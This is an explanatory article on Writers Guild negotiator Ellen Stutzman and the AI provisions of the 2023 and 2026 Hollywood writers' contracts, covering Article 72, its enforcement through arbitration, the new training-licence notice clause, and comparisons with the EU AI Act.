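# Ellen Stutzman and the case for governing workplace AI through union contracts

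## Who Ellen Stutzman is and what she has said about contracts, law and AI

Ellen Stutzman is an American union official and the executive director of the Writers Guild of America West. The union and its smaller ally, the Writers Guild of America East, together form the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents the writers of US films and television series. Stutzman was the WGA's chief negotiator in 2023, when a 148-day strike ended in one of the first union contracts with rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from data. Other union leaders have since argued that unions can use such contracts to set enforceable rules for AI at work sooner than legislatures can. Stutzman has made few remarks on the subject, most of them in the weeks around the 2023 deal and during a visit to Brussels a year later.

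### From research analyst to chief negotiator

Stutzman graduated from Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations in 2004 and became a research analyst at SEIU-UHW, a health care workers' union. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Ellen Stutzman ’04, Chief Negotiator of WGA, Leads Hollywood Writers*, she traces her career to student activism, which included protests on behalf of Florida tomato pickers. She joined WGA West in 2006, again as a research analyst. By 2018 she was assistant executive director, running the departments that handle talent agencies, contracts, legal affairs, research and public policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' post-strike profile, *Ellen Stutzman*.

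She became chief negotiator at short notice. David Young, who had led the union through its previous strike in 2007–08, went on medical leave, and on 28 February 2023 the union told its members that Stutzman would take over. The Los Angeles Times' *WGA chief negotiator David Young replaced due to illness* (2023) reported that talks with the studios were to start on 20 March. In November 2023, the board announced in WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Executive Director Transition* that Young was leaving and that Stutzman would succeed him as executive director.

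She led the negotiations again in 2026. They opened on 16 March and produced a tentative four-year agreement after about three weeks, without a strike by the writers, according to Fortune's *Screenwriters union and Hollywood studios reach a surprise deal* (2026). That spring Stutzman was also on the employer's side of a labor dispute. ArcaMax noted that WGA West's own staff had unionized and were on strike as the studio talks approached. The staff union accused the guild's management of bargaining in bad faith, which management denied, and the two sides agreed on a first contract in May.

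### How a union contract makes rules

In collective bargaining, a union and employers negotiate one binding contract for all the workers it covers. The WGA's contract is the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which it negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), the body that bargains for the studios and streaming companies. US labour law generally requires a private employer to negotiate in good faith with its workers' union over pay, hours and working conditions, but does not require the employer to agree to anything.

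The bargaining process depends on the contract's end date. In 2023 the three-year MBA was to expire on 1 May. In February the WGA's leaders asked members to vote on a list of bargaining goals, and in March the two sides began to exchange proposals. The guild first asked for at least six writers on certain television series and later accepted a scale that starts at three. Stutzman said afterwards that the guild had always expected to come down from its opening numbers.

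Workers can strike once their contract runs out, and the writers did so on 2 May. Many studios had rushed to finish scripts before the deadline, so the strike took time to hurt them. Stutzman told Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, that the AMPTP also had a standard plan to settle with another union first and then tell the writers to take the same terms. She said the plan failed when the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in July. The companies made an offer on 11 August and, when the guild refused it, published it to try to win over its members directly. Serious talks began only in September, with the heads of Netflix, Disney, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery attending, and the two sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September.

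The governing bodies of the two guilds approved the tentative deal on 26 September and called off the strike from just after midnight. The members voted between 2 and 9 October, with 99 percent in favour, and the deal became a contract that bound both sides until the next expiry date. If a union believes that an employer has broken a contract, it can usually take the complaint to arbitration, where a neutral person makes a binding decision. In return, unions commonly promise not to strike while the contract runs, so their power to win new rules is greatest around the expiry date and much weaker in the years between.

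### What she said about the 2023 deal

Stutzman gave her fullest public summary of the AI terms in an NPR interview on 27 September 2023, the day the strike ended, transcribed by WYSO as *Chief WGA negotiator weighs in on tentative union deal*. She said the contract guarantees that companies will not use AI to replace writers, that AI cannot rewrite their work, and that AI will not affect their credits or pay. A company may give a writer AI output as a kind of research material, she said, but the writer writes the script and gets the money and the credit. She had been asked to be very brief, and the exact scope of each guarantee depends on the contract's wording.

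In the same interview she said that "some things are impossible to gain without a strike". She was talking about bonuses for successful streaming shows and access to viewing figures, not AI. The evening before, she had told Deadline that "real AI protections" were among the things the companies had ruled out and then conceded, and said of AI that "they refused to negotiate about that before we went on strike". This is her side's account. NPR asked the AMPTP and the studio heads for an interview, but they declined.

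Two weeks later she explained the guild's tactics to The Cornell Daily Sun. The guild refused to drop its most important proposals, whatever else the companies offered. The companies conceded cheaper items, such as script fees for junior writers, hoping that these would be enough to end the strike, so the guild won the easier items while it held out for the hardest ones. AI was a particularly useful issue because screenwriters, series writers and comedy writers had different complaints about pay, but a fight over AI, she said, "affects everyone".

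She also said that after ratification the guild would have to enforce the agreement, starting by teaching agents, managers and lawyers the new rules, and would keep working on public policy on AI. On 10 October 2023 Foreign Policy and Doha Debates released a podcast episode about the negotiations, *Top negotiator for Hollywood writers traces steps that led to a deal*, which they billed as her most extensive interview up to then.

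### The argument that contracts outpace laws

Two other union leaders have argued for contracts in general terms. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the executive director of SAG-AFTRA, told a union summit in Washington in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, whose members include telephone technicians and customer service staff, goes further in *CWA Is Leading a Worker-Centered Approach to AI and the Future*, writing that "only union contracts can move at the speed of technological change."

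Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises.

1. Employers decide how AI enters the workplace unless something stops them. Cummings comes nearest to stating this, in a passage on how managements used earlier technologies to speed up work and strip it of skill. Stutzman implies it when she recalls that the studios would not discuss AI at all before the strike.
2. A union can withhold its members' labour, and an employer who needs that labour will in the end trade rules for it. This is Stutzman's premise more than anyone's. The companies, she told NPR, "couldn't hold out because they need content".
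3. The contract that results binds the employer at once, and the union can enforce it. Cummings calls such terms "enforceable rules", and Stutzman spoke of going straight on to enforcement. Neither of them dwells on the "at once", which follows from how ratification works.
4. Legislatures move more slowly. Cummings writes that AI is changing jobs "faster than lawmakers can respond", and Crabtree-Ireland's word "fastest" implies the same comparison.

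If all four premises hold, bargaining gives workers enforceable AI rules sooner than legislation does. Stutzman supplies much of the material for the second and third. Her remarks to NPR, Deadline, The Cornell Daily Sun and her audience in Brussels include neither the fourth premise nor the conclusion, which come from Cummings and Crabtree-Ireland.

The second premise depends on the employer being unable to get the work done without the strikers, since that is what makes a strike work. Stutzman gives the actors much of the credit for the 2023 result, which suggests that the 11,500 writers might have waited longer or settled for less on their own. AI could also weaken a strike, because a studio that could get usable scripts from a model would have less reason to give way to striking writers. That makes early bargaining more valuable to a union, but it also makes the 2023 success uncertain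 evidence about a strike in 2030.

The writers' case supports the claim about speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the WGA's members ratified their AI rules less than a year later. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, entered into force in August 2024, ten months after that vote, and its first provisions took effect six months later. But a narrow rule should be quicker to make than a broad one, and the MBA covers one occupation in one industry, while the act covers a market of 27 countries.

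The guild was also lucky with its timing. Its magazine, Written By, recounts that ChatGPT appeared just as the union was preparing to negotiate a new MBA. Had the three-year contract expired in the spring of 2022, the writers' next regular chance to negotiate would have come in 2025, after the AI Act. This weakens Cummings's wording in particular, because a contract can be quick to make but then stay unchanged for years. The writers' 2026 agreement runs for four years, a long time in AI. Cummings's partial answer is that members also use clauses already in their contracts to deal with new AI tools as they arrive. How much that achieves depends on how broad those clauses are.

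Crabtree-Ireland's version is more modest because it compares bargaining with what governments have done so far. But he calls bargaining both "fastest" and "most effective", and evidence that it is fastest doesn't show that it is most effective. He was also speaking during his own union's contract talks with the studios, in which AI was one of the main issues, so he had a strong reason to promote bargaining.

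### Contract and law in the Brussels remarks

Stutzman's most direct comments on legislation come from an October 2024 conference in Brussels, organised by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, with support from UNI Europa, a European federation of service workers' unions. (The organisers date the event to 2 October, Euronews to 3 October.) Readers could easily mistake two other statements for hers. The organisers' report, FES Future of Work's *Rebooting the debate* (2024), opens with a message, credited to the speakers as a group, that whether AI improves or degrades work depends on workers' ability to shape its use through collective bargaining. Oliver Roethig of UNI Europa cited the WGA's negotiations as a model for European unions, according to UNI Global Union's *How creative and cultural workers shape Generative AI* (2024).

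Her own remarks were more limited. She told the conference that producers had stonewalled until the strike brought them back to negotiations, and that the resulting contract treats AI output as research because "AI isn't writing". She asked for "affirmative consent and transparency" when writers' work is used to train AI systems. Speaking to Euronews on the sidelines, she called the AI Act "a good development and a starting point" on transparency, consent and payment, but said its wider effects remained to be seen. She criticized the argument that rules would stifle innovation, saying it can persuade politicians to do nothing. She said that would be a mistake, because nobody had asked companies "to take over everyone's work and create these models".

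She then explained why the contract could not do everything. The guild can negotiate terms of employment with Disney, Sony and Netflix because they employ its members, but those companies did not build the large language models. "But we don't get to speak to OpenAI," she said in an interview Kroet reported in *Hollywood writers AI strike negotiator warns EU, US to remain on guard*. The union doesn't bargain with AI developers that train on film scripts because they don't employ the people who wrote them.

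So she treats law as a complement to the contract because each reaches a party that the other does not, or not as easily, and not because of speed. She had made the same distinction on NPR a year earlier. Asked whether the deal protected screenwriters against AI training, she replied that the studios own the copyright in the scripts, that the guild and the studios were on the same side in objecting to what OpenAI had done, and that the guild would pursue the matter "on a policy basis".

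Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, spoke at the same conference as Stutzman and has repeatedly called for more specific laws on AI in the workplace. Stutzman did not tell Euronews whether she would want such a law in addition to union contracts, which already cover workplace AI for union members.

The guild's conduct fits the complementary reading. On 4 October 2023, while members were still voting on the contract, the screenwriter John August represented the union at a Federal Trade Commission roundtable on AI and creative work. August (2023) describes the event in *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* lists further steps, including support for a California bill that would require AI developers to tell copyright owners how they had used their material. In December 2025, after two years under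 the contract, the guild was writing to California legislative committees about AI and copyright.

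## The 2023 writers' contract: what its AI rules say and how they are enforced

The WGA's AI rules are in Article 72 of the MBA, which fills less than three pages of the 94-page agreement that the Los Angeles Times annotated in *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* Stutzman was summarizing those pages when she said, in an NPR interview transcribed by WYSO, that the contract guarantees companies will not use AI to replace writers.

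### How the guild won the AI terms

On 1 May 2023, the day the old contract ran out, the WGA (2023) published its proposals and the companies' replies. It proposed a ban on using AI to write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for scripts, treatments and the other written work it covers. It also proposed that AI output could not be source material, meaning an earlier work, such as a novel, on which a script is based and which can reduce the writer's credit. Its third AI proposal was a ban on using scripts written under the MBA to train AI. The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

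The writers went on strike the next day. On 4 May the AMPTP (2023) argued that AI needed much more discussion and that writers wanted to use it without any change to their credits. It also said the existing contract excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of scripts from the definition of a writer. If that reading was right, the guild already had part of what it was asking for.

Annual meetings would have left the guild with no AI rules until the next round of talks. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the guild's bargaining committee, who feared that the companies might decide before 2026 that they no longer needed writers. According to Fortune (2023), AI had looked like one of the guild's lesser demands, but no issue resonated more during the strike.

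The companies moved a long way on AI in their offer of 11 August, about 100 days into the strike. As the AMPTP (2023) described it, AI output would not count as literary material or source material, and a writer who rewrote an AI script would get the full fee for a screenplay. Companies would disclose AI material they handed over, and no writer would have to use AI to write. All of this is in the final contract. The main additions between August and the deal of 24 September were regular meetings on AI, a paragraph reserving each side's legal claims over training, a promise by the companies not to evade the pay rules, and detailed terms for writers who choose to use AI. (The AMPTP published an outline, so its full offer may have included some of these.)

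This fits Stutzman's account that the companies would not negotiate on AI until the writers struck. It also suggests that other issues kept the strike going for its last six weeks. The August offer let the writer in charge of a series choose at least two other writers for the staff, regardless of the number of episodes, and included no bonus for successful streaming shows. The September deal set higher minimum numbers for longer series and added the bonus. The guild did not get the ban on AI training it wanted, and the AI terms it did get probably cost the companies less than the staffing and bonus terms, since few companies could have expected to save much by using AI scripts before 2026.

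The memorandum of agreement between the WGA (2023) and the companies took effect on 25 September, on condition that the members ratified it by 12 October, which they did on 9 October.

### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph A defines generative AI, with ChatGPT and Llama among its examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as software used for visual effects.

Paragraph B is the most important. Neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a writer under the MBA, and nothing either produces is literary material. A studio therefore can't reduce a writer's earnings by treating an AI script as an earlier writer's work.

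Paragraph C applies this to a company that gives a writer AI-generated text and tells them to base a script on it. The company must disclose that AI generated the text. It can't treat the text as "assigned material", which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material. The writer also can't lose separated rights because of the text. These are certain rights that the writer of original material keeps even though the company owns the copyright.

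These rules cover only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, which could have left a large loophole. In The Guardian's *How Hollywood writers triumphed over AI*, Adam Conover, a comedian on the guild's negotiating committee, describes a studio that generates a 100,000-word novel with ChatGPT and then pays a writer the lower rate for adapting it. To prevent this, the companies promised not to publish or exploit AI text to evade paragraph C. But the guild would have to prove that purpose, and the promise doesn't cover an AI novel released by an unrelated publisher.

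A writer may use AI if the company consents, and the resulting script counts as the writer's own literary material. Under paragraph D, the writer must also follow the company's AI policies, and the company can refuse consent, for example because AI might weaken its copyright. Paragraph E bars companies from making the use of a text-generating program a condition of employment, though they may require writers to use a plagiarism checker.

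In paragraph F, both sides accept that the law on generative AI is unsettled and reserve their rights. The guild and certain writers remain free to argue that training AI on their scripts is unlawful. The paragraph does not ban studios from training AI on guild members' material without permission, although Susan Abramovitch, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, credited the guild with preventing such training.

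Paragraph G came from the companies' offer of annual meetings. If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's current and intended use of generative AI. Confidentiality agreements cover these meetings. The guild also keeps its right under federal labour law to demand information it needs to enforce the article.

The WGA's summary of the deal is broader than the memorandum in places. Under the summary, a company must tell a writer if any material it provides incorporates AI output. The memorandum requires disclosure only of text "produced by" generative AI, which doesn't cover a script that a writer drafted using AI with the company's consent. Under that wording, a second writer hired to revise the script has no right to know that AI was used. The summary states that the memorandum prevails wherever the two differ.

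### What a writer earns for rewriting an AI screenplay

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film with a budget of at least $5 million and hires a writer to rewrite it in the winter of 2023–24. Without Article 72, the studio could call the job a rewrite, for which the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* for the 2023 contract lists a minimum fee of $42,653.

Article 72 gives this case as an example. The studio must pay the minimum for a screenplay, which was $95,951, plus a supplement for a screenplay with no assigned material. The schedule has no item with that exact name, but the matching one appears to be the $21,328 for a story included in a screenplay. Together they come to $117,279, which is also the minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment.

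| | Rewrite of another writer's screenplay | Rewrite of an AI screenplay under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | $42,653 | $117,279 |
| Credit | The earlier writer's script counts | The AI script does not count as source material |
| Separated rights | The earlier script can rule out the new writer | The AI script cannot rule out the new writer |

The writer earns $74,626 more, or 2.75 times the rewrite fee. If the studio then hires a second writer, that person gets the ordinary rewrite fee, and the first writer's version counts when deciding credit between the two. The first writer is therefore treated the same as someone who wrote the script from scratch.

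The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the screenplay fee covers both a first and a second draft. The fees are also minimums. A well-known screenwriter negotiates a higher fee, and Article 72 doesn't determine how much more that writer can charge for reworking an AI draft than for reworking a colleague's.

Even so, the rule removes the most obvious reason to start with AI, since at minimum rates the studio pays as much as it would for an original script. The companies noted in August that writers would get more protection with an AI script than with one bought from a British writer working outside the MBA. Under this contract, a studio that wanted a cheap first draft for an American writer to rework would do better to buy one from such a writer than to generate it with AI.

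### Whether the contract stops AI from replacing writers

Article 72 defines who counts as a writer and sets what that writer earns, but it doesn't forbid a studio to generate a script, so it lacks the guarantee that Stutzman described. Without breaking any rule in the article, a studio could generate fifty scripts, discard forty-nine and hire one writer at full price for the last. Writers would lose the work of developing the other forty-nine. If the studio filmed an AI script without hiring any writer, there would be no writer for the article's pay and credit rules to protect.

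The guild's summary makes the terms sound stricter. "AI can't write or rewrite literary material" reads like a ban, but it is true by definition, because under paragraph B nothing that AI writes is literary material. The guild had used the same words for its proposal in May, so either it won that demand in full or the words never meant a ban on AI scripts. *The End of the Writers Strike*, an article in a New York University law journal, takes the second view. It argues that the guild saw AI as irreversible, never sought an outright ban and fought instead for writers to receive full pay when they use it. But the proposal on training was plainly a prohibition, and the companies rejected the whole package, so the guild may well have wanted more than it got. The guild's current web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, no longer uses those words and follows the memorandum more closely.

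Critics immediately saw a gap in the AI rules. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers’ Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* pointed out that the deal regulates AI without prohibiting it. NBC New York's *Hollywood's AI issues are far from settled after writers' labor deal* reported doubts that the terms would protect writers as the technology advanced. Abramovitch suspected that the terms might suit the studios. Most countries require a human author for copyright, so having a writer revise an AI draft may give the studio a script it can copyright.

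The guild's answer is mainly financial. It explains on its web page that a company can't give a writer an AI screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, because the writer would count as the first writer. David Goodman, co-chair of the negotiating committee, told NPR (2023) that the deal would protect writers in the future as well as now. In an interview with The Guardian, the MIT economist Simon Johnson called the terms a "fantastic win for writers". These are good arguments about what studios will find worthwhile, but that can change during a three-year contract, particularly if AI scripts come to need less rewriting.

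The same contract sets minimum staffing for television series, though not for feature films, and these rules may do more than Article 72 to keep television writers employed. A series of seven to twelve episodes must have at least five writers, and one of thirteen or more must have at least six, unless one writer is hired to write every episode. Since AI is not a writer under paragraph B, a studio can't count software towards those numbers.

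Copyright law gives studios another reason to hire people. The AMPTP pointed out in May 2023 that AI material can't be copyrighted, and few studios would want to spend $100 million on a film whose script anyone could copy. That protection doesn't come from bargaining, and a court or legislature could weaken it without consulting the guild. Stutzman's statement therefore overstates what the contract guarantees. It is more defensible as a prediction that studios would find it costly or awkward to replace writers while the contract ran.

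### The contract's dates beside the AI Act's

The contract's AI rules took effect quickly, about six months after talks opened on 20 March 2023. The closest comparison in the EU's AI Act is its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that can write scripts.

| | Article 72 | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Spring 2023 | April 2021 (the act as a whole) |
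| Agreement | 24 September 2023 | December 2023 |
| In force | 25 September 2023, after ratification | August 2024 |
| Obligations begin | 25 September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers begin | On ratification, 9 October 2023 | August 2026 |
| End date | 1 May 2026 | None |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules more than five years after it proposed the act. By then the 2023 contract had expired.

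Part of the gap comes from the choice of starting point. The Commission made its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Counting from that release, the guild reached a binding agreement in ten months and the EU's legislators reached a political one in just over a year. The main difference is the time between agreement and enforcement, which was about two weeks for the writers and more than two and a half years for the EU.

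The EU's AI Act serves a different purpose from Article 72 of the writers' contract. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, while Article 72 covers studios' obligations to screenwriters.

### Who can enforce the rules, and how

The guild enforces Article 72 through the MBA's general procedure for complaints. The 2023 deal replaced three arbitrators but otherwise kept the procedure from the 2020 WGA contract. Only the guild can start a claim against a company, so a writer who suspects that a studio passed off an AI script as human work must first persuade the guild to act. If the dispute is over a writer's pay, the writer joins the case as a party.

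Representatives of the two sides first try to settle the dispute informally. If they fail within 14 days, the guild can take it to a committee with three members from each side, where four votes make a binding decision. Either side can skip the committee, or move on to arbitration if the dispute is still open 45 days after the formal notice. The parties choose a neutral arbitrator together or take turns striking names from an agreed list until one remains. The arbitrator is supposed to decide within 60 days of the hearing or the final written arguments. For disputes about screen credit, arbitration is due to begin within five business days.

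An arbitrator could order the studio in the example above to pay the missing $74,626. Awards for unpaid fees under a writer's individual contract are capped at $400,000 per job. In a credit dispute, the arbitrator can also award damages and order the company to redo a film's titles or advertising. But no arbitrator may amend or extend the terms of the MBA, so the guild can't use arbitration to obtain the ban on AI scripts that it failed to write into the contract.

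The guild has promised not to strike while the MBA is in force, with two exceptions that give companies some reason to follow the arbitration procedure. It may strike a company that wrongfully refuses to take part in arbitration, and it may tell writers to withhold their work from a company that ignores an arbitrator's final award. The guild can use either exception only if it first finds a breach.

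Finding a violation is harder than proving what it cost. The disclosure rule depends on the honesty of the company that would benefit from breaking it, and a writer who receives an AI script with a person's name on it may have no way to tell. The guild asks members to report any AI they encounter at work, including AI-generated material and requests to use AI. It can also interview writers on a company's premises and raise suspicions at the twice-yearly meetings. Once it learns the facts, the guild has 18 months to begin a claim over a film and two years for television. No claim can begin more than four years after the events, and a film can easily spend that long in development.

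Members have also reported uses of AI that Article 72 doesn't mention. The guild tells writers to refuse when a company wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because the transcript would amount to free written material. This advice draws on the guild's older campaign against unpaid writing, much as Cummings describes unions using existing terms to deal with new tools.

By 2025, Written By reported, the guild had met individually with every major studio about AI and had seen no evidence that the studios were using it to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material. That is encouraging, and the studios had good financial and legal reasons to hold back. But the guild relied largely on what the companies disclosed and what its members noticed, so it could easily have missed a studio that used AI for early drafts without disclosing it.

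No arbitrator's decision under Article 72 is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the studios have complied, because the hearings are closed and all communications with the arbitrator are confidential. The guild has access to the awards, and the AMPTP receives copies unless the company objects, but the contract doesn't require anyone to publish them. Outsiders can't tell whether the guild has had nothing to complain about, has settled its complaints privately or has failed to detect breaches.

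## The 2026 contract: what bargaining won on AI training and what it did not

The guild's clearest defeat on AI in 2023 was over training. It had asked for a ban on using scripts to train AI but got only a paragraph that preserved each side's legal arguments. When the contract expired in 2026, the guild asked instead that writers be paid whenever a studio licensed their work to an AI developer. It did not win that payment, but it did win the right to be told about some of those licences and to request a meeting.

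### Why training is hard to bargain over

A studio that hires someone to write a script owns the copyright, so it decides whether to license the script for AI training and whether to sue a developer that used it without a licence. The writer has a claim to credit, to residuals (further payments when the studio reuses a film or episode) and, for original material, to separated rights. Stutzman noted in Brussels that the guild can't bargain with the developers.

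That left the guild to ask the studios either to limit their own use of scripts or to act against the developers. The studios had refused the limits in 2023. August, who was on the negotiating committee, wrote that year that the companies had called the technology new and did not want to restrict how they might use it later. He found this unacceptable and added, "We can't spend three years stalling with committees."

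In November 2024 The Atlantic reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had trained models on a huge collection of film and television subtitles, including subtitles from at least 616 episodes of *The Simpsons*. On 11 December the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, and urged them to sue the tech companies. The letter, printed in full in The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism*, accused the studios of having "done nothing to stop this theft".

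The letter also made a legal argument from Article 50 of the MBA, under which the studios hold certain rights of the writers of original works "in trust". The guild reasoned that these include the right to train AI on a work, because writers with separated rights keep every right the contract does not give to the company. As trustees, it argued, the studios must protect that right. The argument would help the creator of a series more than the many writers who later work on it. It also depends on reading a right to AI training into terms that don't mention it.

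The studios declined to comment or did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024). Six months later Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, and two more studio lawsuits against AI companies followed in September 2025. There is no evidence that the guild's letter prompted the lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that the suits allege unauthorised copying but focus on the images and videos that users generate. The suits defend the studios' characters more directly than the writers' scripts.

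Stutzman has said little in public about AI training since the strike, and her clearest statement on it is still her call in Brussels for consent and transparency. In interviews before the 2026 talks, she discussed the willingness to strike, the studios' finances and pay for work during postproduction. She left the case for training payments to August, who was by then co-chair of the negotiating committee.

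### The 2026 round

August presented the demand as an old principle applied to a new technology. In an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, he said that the studios own the copyright, but writers get a share when their employers make money from reusing their work. He wanted "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work". The demand was timely because in December 2025 Disney had become the first studio to license its characters to OpenAI, for use in the video generator Sora.

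Talks opened on 16 March and ended in a deal on 4 April, almost four weeks before the old contract expired. The WGA (2026) announced that members ratified it on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456. Screen Daily reported that the guild had more than 11,000 members and that roughly 9,000 had voted in 2023. The guild's staff were still on strike at the time of the vote, and their demands included AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*.

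### What the new clause says

The memorandum of agreement between the WGA (2026) and the companies adds a notice requirement to paragraph G of Article 72, which already provided for meetings about AI twice a year. A company "shall give written notice to the Guild" when it licenses literary material written under the MBA to "a non-affiliated third party", in return for compensation, to train a generative AI system to create new outputs. The requirement covers only "public-facing" systems that are on the market. If the guild asks, the company must meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any, subject to appropriate confidentiality agreements".

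The WGA's summary of the deal and its web page on AI word the rule differently. As in 2023, the memorandum prevails over the summary.

| | Memorandum | Guild's summary | Guild's web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Literary material | Scripts and the productions based on them | Scripts and the productions based on them |
| AI system | Public-facing and commercially available | Commercial | Commercial |
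| Who gets the licence | An unaffiliated company, for compensation | Not specified | AI developers |
| Pay | "Remuneration, if any" is a topic for the meeting | Writers' pay is a topic for the meeting | The notice covers writers' pay |

The memorandum's narrower wording leaves out a kind of deal studios have already made. In September 2024, Lionsgate announced that the start-up Runway would build it a model to help with tasks such as storyboarding. A studio could probably make a similar deal now without notifying the guild, because the model would not be public-facing. A studio that trains its own model or licenses scripts to a sister company doesn't have to give notice either, although the guild can ask about the studio's own use of AI at the twice-yearly meetings.

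It is less clear whether the clause covers finished films. Literary material is the written work, and a developer can train a model on a film or its subtitles without obtaining the script. The guild could argue, as it assumes in its summary, that a licence for the film includes the script, but the memorandum doesn't settle this.

The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild may learn of a licence only after the studio has signed it. The memorandum also does not specify whose remuneration the two sides would discuss. The guild's versions refer to pay for writers, but the memorandum's wording could also mean the fee the developer pays the studio.

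If a studio conceals a licence for AI training, the guild can presumably go to arbitration, since the memorandum expressly excludes another new rule, about producers who ask for rewrites, but not this one. But an arbitrator could not award writers a share of the licence fee, because the clause doesn't give them one. For ordinary reuse, an hour-long episode on one of the largest streaming services earns $89,370 in residuals over three years at the contract's first-year rates, but the contract sets no payment for licensing the same episode's script for AI training.

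### Why the guild settled for notice

Health care was the guild's most urgent problem. TheWrap's *WGA’s Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage* reported before the talks that the health fund was on course to exhaust its reserves within three years. The fund received $219.8 million in contributions in 2025 and spent $281.7 million, a shortfall of about $62 million. The new contract should bring in at least $321 million more over four years, with $280 million in new money from the companies and the rest from funds for parental leave. The companies' share averages $70 million a year, a little more than the 2025 shortfall.

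The fund also weakened the guild's ability to strike over anything else. Companies' contributions are a percentage of what writers earn, so a long strike would have cut the fund's income just as its reserves were running out. The deal that saved the fund also raises members' premiums, and from July 2027 they must earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759.

Union-covered television writing jobs also fell by 1,319 from 2023 to 2024, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. Annual contributions to the guild's health plan fell by 9 percent between 2022 and 2025, even though the contribution rate rose from 11.5 percent in September 2023 to 13 percent in May 2025, which suggests that the earnings they are based on fell by more.

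These figures don't show that AI caused the decline. The guild attributes it to a contraction of the industry, and TheWrap attributes it to studios approving fewer productions. The 2023 strikes also stopped work for months. In 2025 the guild still had no evidence that the major studios were using AI to generate scripts.

The studios did not want to set a price. TheWrap reported that the discussion of licensing stalled quickly, especially after Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI collapsed. The AMPTP cited the collapse as an example of how far the studios were from earning money from AI licences. That was reasonable grounds for refusing writers a share of current revenue, but weaker grounds for refusing a formula for future revenue. If the studios expected to earn nothing from licences, promising writers a percentage would have cost them nothing. They probably wanted to keep the terms open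 until they knew what the licences were worth.

Uncertain law gave the studios another reason to wait. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that courts had not settled whether training counts as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He doubted that studios would make another major licensing deal until their lawyers were sure of their legal position. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that the directors' union also obtained transparency rules on licensing in 2026, so the studios seem to have been willing to concede disclosure more than once.

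Critics thought the writers had got too little. Wells (2026), in *Reject the Writers Guild of America sellout contract!* on the World Socialist Web Site, complained that the deal had no meaningful AI protections and that the union had not even asked members to authorise a strike. In The Ankler's *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t*, the columnist Richard Rushfield accused the guild of putting AI off in 2023 and then again. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that licensing writers' work had become only slightly more onerous for studios.

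The negotiators answered that they already had the protections that mattered most. August said before the talks that the 2023 rules had "held up" and that studios were neither trying to replace writers with AI nor feeding writers' scripts into it to generate substitutes. The guild concluded that advances in AI since 2023 largely did not require changing those rules. August also credited the companies with being ready to talk on the first day, and described the contract as a deal to secure the health plan.

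This is a good answer to Wells, because the 2023 rules remain in force and rejecting the deal would have put the health money at risk. It is weaker on training, which those rules never covered. August had asked for payment as a "foundation", but the guild accepted a promise to talk, the kind of arrangement he had warned against in 2023. The promise still has some use, because the guild would learn from the notices which studios were selling licences and could demand a share in the next round with better evidence.

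### Four years without another round

The next round of bargaining, however, is due in 2030. The studios wanted a five-year contract, and the guild agreed to four years instead of the usual three. Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, August's co-chair, had told TheWrap in March that longer gaps between negotiations were "exactly the wrong lesson to take away from 2023", but she and August accepted the four-year term three weeks after the talks began. August pointed out afterwards that the guild had signed four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three-year ones, which it could do again when this contract ends.

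The contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, longer than the 40 months between ChatGPT's release and the deal. In those 40 months, AI went from a minor item in the guild's plans to a main issue in a strike. Neither side can formally call for new negotiations until the end of January 2030, 90 days before the contract expires. If a studio sells a large training licence in 2027, the guild can ask for a meeting but generally can't strike to get writers paid.

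The guild can still press claims under its existing contract terms. Stutzman told TheWrap that the guild failed to win an agreement on postproduction pay in 2023 but pursued claims for individual writers and got companies to pay them. Those claims were for pay below the contract's existing minimums. The contract sets no minimum fee for AI training, so similar claims over training would have a much weaker basis.

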